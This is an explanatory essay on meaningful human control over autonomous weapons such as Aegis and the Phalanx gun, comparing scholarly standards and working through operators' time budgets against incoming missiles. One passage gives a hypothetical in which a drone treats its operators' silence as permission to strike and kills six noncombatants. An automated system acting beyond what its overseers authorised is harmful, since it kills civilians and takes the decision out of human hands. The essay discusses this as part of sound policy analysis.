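# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons in time-critical decisions

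## What autonomous weapons are and where the human stands

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Most of those in service defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles, shells and aircraft, which often arrive too fast for a crew to aim at by hand. The US Navy first installed one of the best known, the Phalanx gun, in 1980. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 armed forces have air defence systems, and examine the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems.

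People supervise almost all of these weapons while they run. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued about whether this supervision amounts to meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough understanding, authority and influence over a use of force for it to count as their decision. The question is hardest for time-critical decisions, which are useful only if someone makes them within seconds or a few minutes. The standard example is whether to intercept an incoming missile.

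### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an anti-ship missile is approaching a US destroyer fitted with Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides air defence into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and the pairing of a weapon with each threat, engagement, and assessment of the result.

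Before a missile appears, Aegis operators write "doctrine statements", rules that tie an automatic action to conditions such as an object's position or speed, and choose which of these rules to switch on. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main rules.

When the radar detects an echo, the computers open a track, the running record of one object. A rule named Drop-Track can remove tracks from the display if they match preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. By switching on such a rule, the crew may have decided well in advance which kinds of tracks the operator will not see.

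The computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file. In manual mode, an operator then labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When the identification rule is on, the software assigns the label. A wrong label carries through to every later step unless somebody catches it.

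Next the ship has to match weapons to threats. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article about Aegis, describes operators selecting the weapon while software calculates the timing and the intercept point. The operator's role depends on the mode. Under Auto SM (Standard Missile), the system identifies threatening targets and notifies the operator, who must engage them manually. Under Auto-Special, the system fires without human action at anything that meets the set parameters, though an operator can halt the engagement. According to Watermolen, the whole path from detection to engagement takes seconds.

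If the interceptors miss, the ship still has the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet, the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire. The crew can also run the gun manually, according to the technical description *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, but by the time a missile is this close, a person has little to deliberate about.

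The last step is assessing whether the target went down or needs another shot. With the longer-range missiles, a person may have a moment to look at the result and hold fire. When the Phalanx is on automatic, its software makes this check too.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whatever its other capabilities. The ICRC points out in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that the person who activates such a weapon does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

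A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to be autonomous. The US Defense Department has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel landmine goes off whenever enough weight presses on it, so its mechanism is perfectly predictable, but no one knows in advance who the victim will be. Most existing autonomous weapons run on simple fixed rules rather than machine learning. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition.

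States discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have not accepted the argument that a crew in effect chooses the targets by writing the rules. Their draft characterisation, in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, treats a system as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. An explanation in a United Nations transcript from September 2026 distinguishes between personnel picking out a particular group themselves, such as one enemy formation, and giving the system a class of targets within which it determines what to strike. Auto-Special falls into the second category.

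A remotely piloted weapon falls outside the definition. Drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper may handle some of their own flying, but Horowitz and Scharre (2015) stress in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a person always controls any use of their weapons. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded, because a person still decides whether to attack. The same 2017 survey counted 50 weapon systems that recognise targets automatically but leave the decision to attack to an operator. Some border sentry guns, for example, detect and select people by themselves but need a human's authorisation to fire.

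These categories are clearly defined, but the same hardware can fall into more than one. A destroyer's software makes recommendations in Auto SM mode, but in Auto-Special mode the same ship, with the same radar and crew, is operating an autonomous weapon. It makes more sense to treat autonomy as a property of the mode than of the machine. The British Ministry of Defence made a similar point about drones in 2011, writing that it would be "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors.

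### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's position borrow from the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When a human is *in the loop*, the machine cannot complete an engagement without them. When a human is *on the loop*, the machine can complete an engagement by itself, but the human watches and may step in. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine completes the engagement and nobody can intervene.

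Writers do not all draw these boundaries in the same place. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels of control:

- people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack;
- people choose from a list of targets that a program suggests;
- the program selects the target and a person must approve;
- the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto;
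- the program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

They count only the top two as "in the loop". Many others would put approval there too, since without it nothing happens.

A more useful distinction is what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. In *consent mode*, such as Auto SM, it fires only if a person approves the engagement. In *veto mode*, such as Auto-Special, it fires unless a person stops it in time.

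Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, required approval can become a time-limited veto in practice. This is persuasive about the quality of the operator's thinking, since someone with a few seconds to approve is hardly deliberating. But consent and veto modes still fail differently. If the operator freezes, a ship in consent mode may not stop an incoming missile, while a ship in veto mode may shoot down an airliner.

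A system can also appear to require human approval but act unless a human refuses. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that asks its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle fifteen seconds before the vehicle reaches a residential area. With three seconds left, they are still deliberating. With one second left and no answer either way, the software treats the lack of an answer as permission, and the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

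### A contested phrase and a working definition

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a critique of UK policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little unless it specifies what that control involves. It asked for control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements: adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

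Read strictly, the demand for a positive action rules out veto mode. Yet Article 36 knew that ship-mounted anti-missile systems already attacked automatically. It noted the argument that their use is lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where and for how long it operates. It also complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting those limits.

People then began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without its qualifier. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that some people applied it to whole weapon systems, others to their critical functions and others to single attacks. The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from a Defense Department directive.

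Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, calls the human on the loop, who supervises a weapon in veto mode, an "overseer" who makes sure the system operates as intended and can interrupt it if necessary. According to the ICRC, such a person needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls in order to intervene. A working definition of an overseer is therefore a person who keeps the authority, knowledge and means to stop or redirect a weapon that carries out individual engagements itself. Authority is on neither list, but the definition includes it because an operator who has a stop button but no permission to press it cannot oversee the weapon.

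This describes a role but doesn't establish whether the person who fills it has meaningful control, and the ICRC doubts that they do. It regards supervision with the power to deactivate the weapon as an "absolute minimum", and warns that operators may trust the machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, or come to regard it as the responsible party.

### Why seconds make the case hard

In missile defence, the interceptor and its target both move extremely fast. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that human involvement adds lag and makes a successful interception less likely, but that human operators also prevent mistaken shootdowns. The speed that justifies handing the engagement to a machine also leaves the overseer no time to check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require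 human involvement in lethal decisions, argues more generally that the conditions that make autonomy necessary are also those in which AI models are most dangerously fragile and operators most inclined to over-trust them. This is an advocate's argument, but in missile defence, at least, the lack of time follows almost directly from the speeds involved.

Having only seconds to decide does not by itself rule out meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They consider the pilot to be in meaningful control, and few people would disagree. But the pilot has to make only one decision, about a target the pilot is already focused on. An overseer in veto mode has to notice that the machine is about to make a mistake, be confident enough to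 overrule it, and act before it fires. If the overseer hesitates, the engagement may go ahead, but stopping it is not always safe either, because halting a correct engagement leaves the ship open to the missile.

The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that they always alert a person, and leave enough time to respond, before an attack begins. This seems feasible for a weapon that searches for targets. For one that defends a ship, the operator has at most the time before the enemy's missile arrives, however the weapon is designed. Long waits are also a problem. Trabucco points out that an autonomous weapon may sit idle for long periods, and people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens.

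Nobody fully understands how the operator and the machine affect each other. Even the wording on a screen may matter. Trabucco suggests that a display reporting a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile might draw a different response from one stressing the 5 per cent chance that it is not. If designers cannot predict the operator's response, oversight cannot simply rely on the operator's veto.

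CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis gives some reason to think that institutions can strengthen human control a good deal through the way they train, staff, test and support the people at the console. The US Army's Patriot missile defence has nearly the same modes as the Navy's Aegis, from manual identification up to automatic fire with a human veto. But the Army built its training and doctrine around trusting the system, while the Navy built its own around the judgement of its sailors.

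## What would make human control meaningful

The comparison of Patriot and Aegis suggests that a veto is not enough for meaningful control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, begin with two arrangements that most people reject. In one, a machine applies force without any human control. In the other, a person presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without really understanding what is happening. Horowitz and Scharre describe an even emptier role, in which someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on. Nobody would say that this person controls the weapon, even though they fire every shot.

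It is harder to say what this person is missing. The main proposals agree about the light bulb and disagree about the Phalanx.

### Three lists of conditions

Roff, a political scientist, and Moyes, who runs Article 36, wrote their paper for the diplomats at the CCW. They name four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use;
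- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The third element requires a person to start the weapon while the information they are acting on is still relevant, but it doesn't require a person to intervene afterwards. The intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out that stops a gun from firing towards a friendly ship would count.

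Roff and Moyes are much stricter about the level of command at which humans must exercise control. They want human legal judgement over each attack, at the tactical level, and do not accept general orders from higher up as a substitute. They also require that a weapon not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. But they concede that nobody has defined in practical terms how long one attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

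Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces use weapons today, asked what the accepted uses have in common, and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that control is effective. No single person needs all of the information. A pilot may rely on the people who picked the target, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

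*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) starts from the psychology of reasoning. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the slow kind. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, accept what they are told and fail to notice what evidence is missing. For example, they may mistake a man firing a rifle for a hostile target because they don't notice that he is protecting his goats from a wolf.

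Sharkey grades the five levels of control that Bode and Watts later adapted. His ideal is level 1, where a person deliberates about a specific target. Level 2, choosing from a list, could be acceptable if the person really deliberates, though a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry. He rejects the other three levels. Level 3 is consent mode, in which a person approves the program's choice. Against it he cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Level 4 is veto mode, in which a person has a limited time to stop the attack. He objects that this leaves no room for doubt and that an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Level 5 has no human involvement.

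He ends with five necessary conditions. A commander or operator should:

- have a full picture of the target area and what is happening there when starting a specific attack;
- be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning of the attack;
- take an active cognitive part in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely incidental and accidental effects;
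- have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre had already criticised an earlier version of these conditions, which Sharkey's organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, put forward in 2014. They write that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. If this kind of control has hardly ever existed in war, its absence does not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

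That objection is fair against the word "full" and the abort condition, but weaker against the demand for time to deliberate. Sharkey could drop both and still say that a person with three seconds is not judging anything. Horowitz and Scharre's method has its own weakness. They require that a definition not exclude weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, so those weapons pass more or less automatically. Their list is a good description of what people have accepted, but it can't show that people were right to accept it.

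### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if the action comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions for machines.

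*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour should change if the reasons change. A ship's gun that tracks the captain's reasons fires at a missile heading for the ship but not at an airliner.

*Tracing* means that at least one identifiable person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. An engineer who fully understands the software but considers its use solely the navy's responsibility doesn't meet this condition, nor does a captain who accepts full responsibility for a machine without understanding it.

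Neither condition specifies a veto button or a minimum number of seconds. An operator with a veto improves tracking only if they would notice a reason to stop and act on it in time. A machine that nobody can interrupt might still track human reasons rather well. Control therefore need not depend on the last few seconds, when it is weakest. But tracking is hard to verify, because the relevant reasons include those that arise in situations nobody thought to test.

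### Rules that vary with the mission

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue against applying one formula to every weapon, as all these standards do. They derive three functions that the human has to perform, each from a common complaint about autonomous weapons.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the human keeps a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm around the target. As an *accountability attractor*, the human is involved closely enough that somebody can be held criminally responsible if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

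How much control these functions take depends on the circumstances, so Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for (defence or attack, objects or people, targets chosen beforehand or found on the way), where it operates (above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are about) and how it works. The "then" part names a level on Sharkey's scale, slightly modified. For any weapon that no rule covers, the default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions along these lines:

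- A supervisor with a veto (level 4) may be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming shells and missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting.
- Human approval (level 3) may be enough when planners have already chosen the targets. It may also do for attacks on people or crewed targets where there are no civilians, as on the high seas, because somebody can still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering.
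- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, and push the requirement back up to level 1 or 2.

Israel's Harpy NG and the Phalanx both fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time, the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a human veto as sufficient control for the Phalanx but not for the Harpy.

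The strict default is the most useful part of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and constraining the rest. A government can respond to that approach by arguing that its new weapon falls outside the bans, whereas the strict default would require it to first persuade other states to agree to an exception.

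The scheme has a gap in the hardest cases. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), an earlier report by the same two authors, acknowledges in a footnote that defence against sudden or massed attacks may need a response faster than any human can follow. It suggests a special regime with extra design effort, such as a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. That may help a little, but a person who cannot follow an engagement cannot be its fail-safe actor, and the authors insist that all three functions hold in every case.

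### One gun under every standard

On a warship in open water, a captain who expects a missile attack might put a gun like the Phalanx on automatic. The gun is set to fire only at missiles, and a trained operator watches it and can stop it.

| Standard | Does the gun pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes: four elements, applied to each attack | Depends on what one attack is | The gun is predictable and the crew know what it is for. If one order covers one incoming raid, it passes. If the gun stays on and takes on raid after raid without a new order, it fails. |
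| Horowitz and Scharre: three components | Yes | The informed decision is the captain's decision to switch the gun on. Nobody has to approve each target, provided that testing and training are adequate. |
| Sharkey: levels of control | No | A timed veto is level 4. |
| Sharkey: five conditions | No | The operator can halt the gun, but has no time to deliberate and takes no active part in the individual engagement. |
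| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Yes, in situations that somebody foresaw | The gun responds to the approach of a missile. It responds to a reason for holding fire only if designers or crew have allowed for that reason, or the operator acts in time. |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Yes, with a competent captain | The captain understands the gun and accepts responsibility for putting it on automatic. |
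| Amoroso and Tamburrini: if-then rules | Yes, once states agree on the exception | The gun is purely defensive, its targets are objects and the setting is structured. Without an agreed exception, the stricter default applies. |

Much of the disagreement is about which decision matters for human control. The captain who activates the system is informed and has time to think, but the operator can barely keep up with each engagement. Horowitz and Scharre explicitly focus on the activation decision. In their view, people control such systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate the systems, and switching them off when the context is no longer right.

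Several of the passes no longer hold if the captain also sets the gun to fire at aircraft. The target may then have people in it, so Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules require human approval rather than just a veto, even on the high seas. The ship would need veto mode against missiles and consent mode against aircraft. But the right mode can apply only after the system has told a missile from an aircraft, and the human is there to catch mistakes in that identification.

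### If the machines became more accurate than people

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of why human control should be required. On the first, it is a way to ensure that people use weapons lawfully. On the second, it is a separate principle that would forbid a weapon without such control even if the weapon obeyed every existing law. They ask what problem remains once a machine does obey every law. If control is valuable only because it prevents errors, the case for it weakens as machines improve.

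As a weapon makes fewer mistakes, a human veto prevents fewer mistaken shots but wrongly stops about as many correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator catches half of the machine's mistakes but also stops one in a hundred correct engagements. If the machine is wrong in one engagement out of ten, then over a thousand engagements the operator prevents 50 mistaken shots and stops 9 correct ones, so the veto is clearly worth having. If the machine is wrong only once in a thousand, then over two thousand engagements the same operator prevents about one mistaken shot and stops about 20 correct ones. The veto may still be worth having, since shooting down an airliner is far worse than leaving one missile to the next layer of defence, but somebody would have to show this for each weapon.

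Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that average performance doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a machine makes. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems have made them mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that hardly any person would make. A machine that does better overall can therefore still make mistakes that a human would have caught. This is a good reason to keep a person in the decision wherever there is time to look. In the calculation, this difference between human and machine errors raises the share of mistakes that the operator catches, but it doesn't help an operator who sees only a symbol on a screen for two seconds.

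In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend human control on other grounds. They grant for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers do. They argue that this law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier who may lawfully shoot can always decide not to. Their best-known example comes from George Orwell, who had an enemy soldier in his sights during the Spanish Civil War and did not fire, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran.

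They do not rest the argument on compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and hatred, which a critic can fairly count against human control. They value the choice itself, whatever the motive, for two reasons. The first is dignity. As long as people decide, neither the soldier nor the target is acting out a script, and the target may still hope. The second is the scale of killing. Armies now use only some of the force that the law allows, and machines that attacked every lawful target they found could use all of it.

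Shany and Shereshevsky add two caveats. If autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice. If engineers built machines that imitated human restraint, the argument based on the law's permissive structure would weaken, though Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that any state plans this.

Somebody still chooses to deploy the machine, and could choose not to. The paper acknowledges that when a programmed attack is lawful, it isn't obvious what separates the soldier's decision from that of the people who programmed and sent the weapon. It answers that only a person present at the last moment can depart from the plan. But many ordinary weapons leave little room for this either. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the man with the trousers, so it can refuse to fire, but not because of anything about him. The argument therefore distinguishes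 soldiers at close range from machines better than it distinguishes long-range weapons from autonomous ones. It also supports a veto only where the overseer can see who is about to die and has time to let that affect the decision.

The case for refusal holds however accurate machines become, but it hardly applies when the ship's gun is firing at a missile, because there is nobody aboard the missile to spare and declining to shoot would endanger the crew. The case from error does apply, because the "missile" might be an aircraft, but it weakens as machines improve. For missile defence, then, whether a human veto is worth having depends largely on how often operators catch mistakes and how often they cause them. Even a very good machine will sometimes kill the wrong people, so people will still want someone to answer for the outcome, but the captain who switched the gun on may be enough to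 satisfy that wish.

### Whether the operator's judgement is still their own

All of these standards assume a person who stands somewhat apart from the machine and judges what it does. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that such a person exists. She argues that most writers on the subject treat technology as a neutral tool that its user directs, but that an operator inside an AI-enabled weapon system is better understood as one of the system's parts. The screens, the data and the pace shape what the operator notices, which options seem natural and, eventually, what control seems to mean.

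She describes three limits. On the cognitive limit, she follows Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning and adds that operators come to see the computer as the expert and feel like novices themselves. She also cites a study which found that military personnel, in particular, see autonomous weapons as having something like a mind. The study was a master's thesis, so its finding should carry only modest weight.

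Human control is limited by what the operator can know. To intervene sensibly, an operator has to recognise the situation from memory, but such memories take time and experience to build, and frequent software updates may make them outdated. Schwarz compares a computer's recommendation to kill with the same order from a commander. The operator probably knows enough about the commander's background, training and prejudices to judge whether to challenge the order, but has no comparable basis for suspecting an opaque system.

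The third limit is time. Schwarz gives the examples of the Phalanx and SeaRAM, a related ship defence that fires missiles. Both complete their task within seconds. She quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that when a machine outpaces us "we may not know until too late" when to turn it off.

Schwarz judges all this by Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which also underlies tracking and tracing, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Under this theory, people are responsible only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the outcome, and decide in a way that is their own. She doubts that operators of intelligent weapons can meet these conditions, and fears that soldiers will gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions at all.

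In the same article, she allows that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limits, although updates to the system make this harder. She also thinks the concept of meaningful human control is still useful in law because it secures a minimum of human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and want weapons whose data people can interpret and which can explain why they are about to attack. They also want training that teaches operators where the system is likely to fail. They accept that weapons unable to give such explanations are incompatible with meaningful control, and that most deep neural networks could not give them in 2019.

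Horowitz and Scharre's example of a fighter pilot is harder for Schwarz to explain. The pilot relies wholly on machines but still seems to be in control, because a trained pilot understands what the missile will do and what its limits are. Dependence on machines cannot be enough to destroy control, or hardly any modern soldier would have it, so Schwarz needs the stronger claim that AI makes it impossible for people to understand the machines they depend on. That is plausible for systems that learn from data and change with every update, but much less so for a gun that follows fixed rules and whose behavior a crew can learn over years.

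Schwarz's point about time, however, applies just as much to simple machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions offer a way around it, because the required understanding can rest with a captain or a designer who is not in a hurry. Such people also work with screens and models that shape their judgement, as Schwarz could point out, but they have days to run tests, ask colleagues and change their minds. It is hard to see why their judgement would then be any less their own than in other complicated work.

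### Is the term too vague to regulate with?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude". The phrase might seem to settle the problem while only shifting the argument to what "meaningful" means, or it might lead states to adopt bad policies. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, made a similar criticism in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), whose title refers to the term.

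The same two writers also defend the vagueness of "meaningful human control", which they call "constructive ambiguity". Governments can understand the phrase without technical expertise. It let states with opposed positions discuss the same thing, and it moved the discussion away from the definition of autonomy, on which they were stuck. Many states that were unenthusiastic about a ban were interested in human control. By 2018 the CCW's expert group could agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force.

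This is evidence that the phrase helped, but the agreement was limited, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that consensus went no further. Seven years later, Shany and Shereshevsky still described consensus on meaningful human control as elusive.

Roff and Moyes have a better answer to the charge that "meaningful" is vague. They treat the word as a placeholder until states work out which form of control is necessary. They add that requiring weapons to comply with existing law seems firmer but is vague too. Legal duties apply to an "attack", and a government with long-endurance autonomous weapons could define a single attack broadly enough to cover a whole region for days. Requiring human control over each attack is meant to prevent this.

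The proposals have also converged to some extent, apparently even among people who disagree about autonomous weapons. The framework in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* has five facets: awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. Nearly all of these appear in some form in Roff and Moyes's list or in Horowitz and Scharre's.

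There is no agreement on how much information and time a person needs to have meaningful control, and whether a ship's automatic missile-defence gun meets the standard depends on those amounts. If a treaty required meaningful human control without defining it, one navy could certify its gun because the captain had made an informed decision to switch it on, while another government could call the same gun illegal because nobody had time to think about the target. To prevent this, the drafters would have to say whether the attack that a human must control is one missile, one raid, or everything the gun fires at until somebody switches it off.

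## How much time the overseer has

For a ship under missile attack, the overseer's time is mostly a matter of arithmetic. An incoming missile comes into view at one distance, and the interceptor has to meet it at a shorter one. The missile's speed determines how long it takes to cover the gap, and the machine needs some of those seconds for itself. What remains is the *time budget*, the time left for human judgement:

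T = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

Ousborne explains in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that late detection, slow reactions and slow interceptors all move the interception closer to the ship. Debris can then damage the ship even if the interceptor hits its target.

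### A worked example

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. For a radar at height h on a planet of radius R, Pythagoras gives the distance d to the horizon: (R + h)² = R² + d². Because h is tiny compared with R, d is very nearly √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further. As the engineering site RF Essentials explains, engineers allow for this by using a radius four-thirds of the real one. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, d then comes to about 4.12√h. The missile is also above the surface, so its own horizon distance adds to the radar's:

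radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* uses the same formula, with 3.57 in place of 4.12 if there were no atmosphere.

These numbers are illustrative. With the radar 20 metres above the sea and the missile 5 metres above it, the radar horizon is about 27.6 km away. Suppose the interceptor has to meet the missile 5 km from the ship, the software needs 6 seconds to form a reliable track, and the interceptor flies for 7 seconds. The missile travels 22.6 km between the horizon and the interception.

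| | Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | Supersonic missile, 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to interception | about 75 s | about 27 s |
| Tracking and interceptor flight | 13 s | 13 s |
| Time budget | about 62 s | just over 13 s |
| One operator's time per missile, if four arrive at once | about 15 s | about 3 s |

According to RANE's *United States the supersonic anti ship missile threat* (2008), the final stage of the Russian "Sizzler" missile flies about 20 feet above the sea and covers its last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, a speed of roughly 800 metres per second.

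The supersonic missile is less than three times as fast as the subsonic one, but it leaves the overseer less than a quarter of the time, because the machine takes 13 seconds in both cases. Better equipment can recover some of the loss. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres would add about 25 seconds against the subsonic missile and 9 against the supersonic one. Ousborne describes radar upgrades that cut the time to form a track from several seconds to less than one. In the supersonic example, saving five seconds would give the overseer over a third more time.

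All this assumes the best case, in which the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Ousborne expected that, in some conditions, a new infrared sensor would detect small supersonic missiles at nearly twice the range of the radars then in service. Those radars must therefore sometimes have detected such missiles well inside the horizon. If the ship in the example first detects the supersonic missile at half the horizon distance, the missile will reach the interception point in about ten seconds, but the machine needs thirteen. The ship then cannot intercept it at 5 km, even if nobody takes any time to decide.

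The ballistic missiles that the Houthi movement has fired at ships in the Red Sea come down from a great height, so the horizon limits detection much less, but they travel at about Mach 5. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which transcribes a CBS television report from February 2024, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason says his ship detects them one to two minutes before they arrive. He has 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, at most a quarter of the warning time.

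### How fast people notice, understand, decide and act

An overseer needs at least about half a second to intervene. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, gives this as the approximate lag between seeing a problem and acting on it, even for someone paying perfect attention. It doesn't include time to consider whether the action is right.

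An operator whose attention is elsewhere can use up all the available time just noticing a problem. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) say that an operator who has lost situation awareness may take from seconds to minutes to recognize a problem after it starts. Situation awareness is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

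NASA researchers timed 1,075 routine radio calls in a simulation where each pilot remotely managed several air taxis. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) reports an average of 14.6 seconds per exchange with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. These times include the controller's reply, so they don't measure decision time. Still, asking permission to cross a stretch of airspace took about as long as the overseer has in total against the supersonic missile.

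Trained crews who expect an attack can respond within seconds. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters that responding to a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time, the crew had to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, and make sure nobody was out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

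This is good evidence that people can make a decision in ten or fifteen seconds, but the decision was fairly easy because no airliner descends on a ship at Mach 5. The overseer's hardest task is to notice that a track labelled hostile is something else, and none of these figures measures how long that takes. An airliner is slower than even the subsonic missile in the example and flies high enough for radar to detect it from hundreds of kilometres away, so an operator should have minutes to identify it, unless a raid takes up that time. Friendly fighters and their missiles are also fast, so the operator doesn't have the same margin with them.

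### Several missiles at once

Attackers can plan for the operator's limits. According to Ousborne, by 1993 French and Swedish manufacturers were describing how their missiles could adjust thrust or route so that several would arrive at almost the same time.

People can switch quickly between tasks, but they solve complex problems one at a time, as Cummings and Mitchell point out, so the problems form a queue. If each decision takes four seconds and four supersonic missiles appear together, an operator who never pauses finishes the decisions after 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The last one comes more than two seconds too late.

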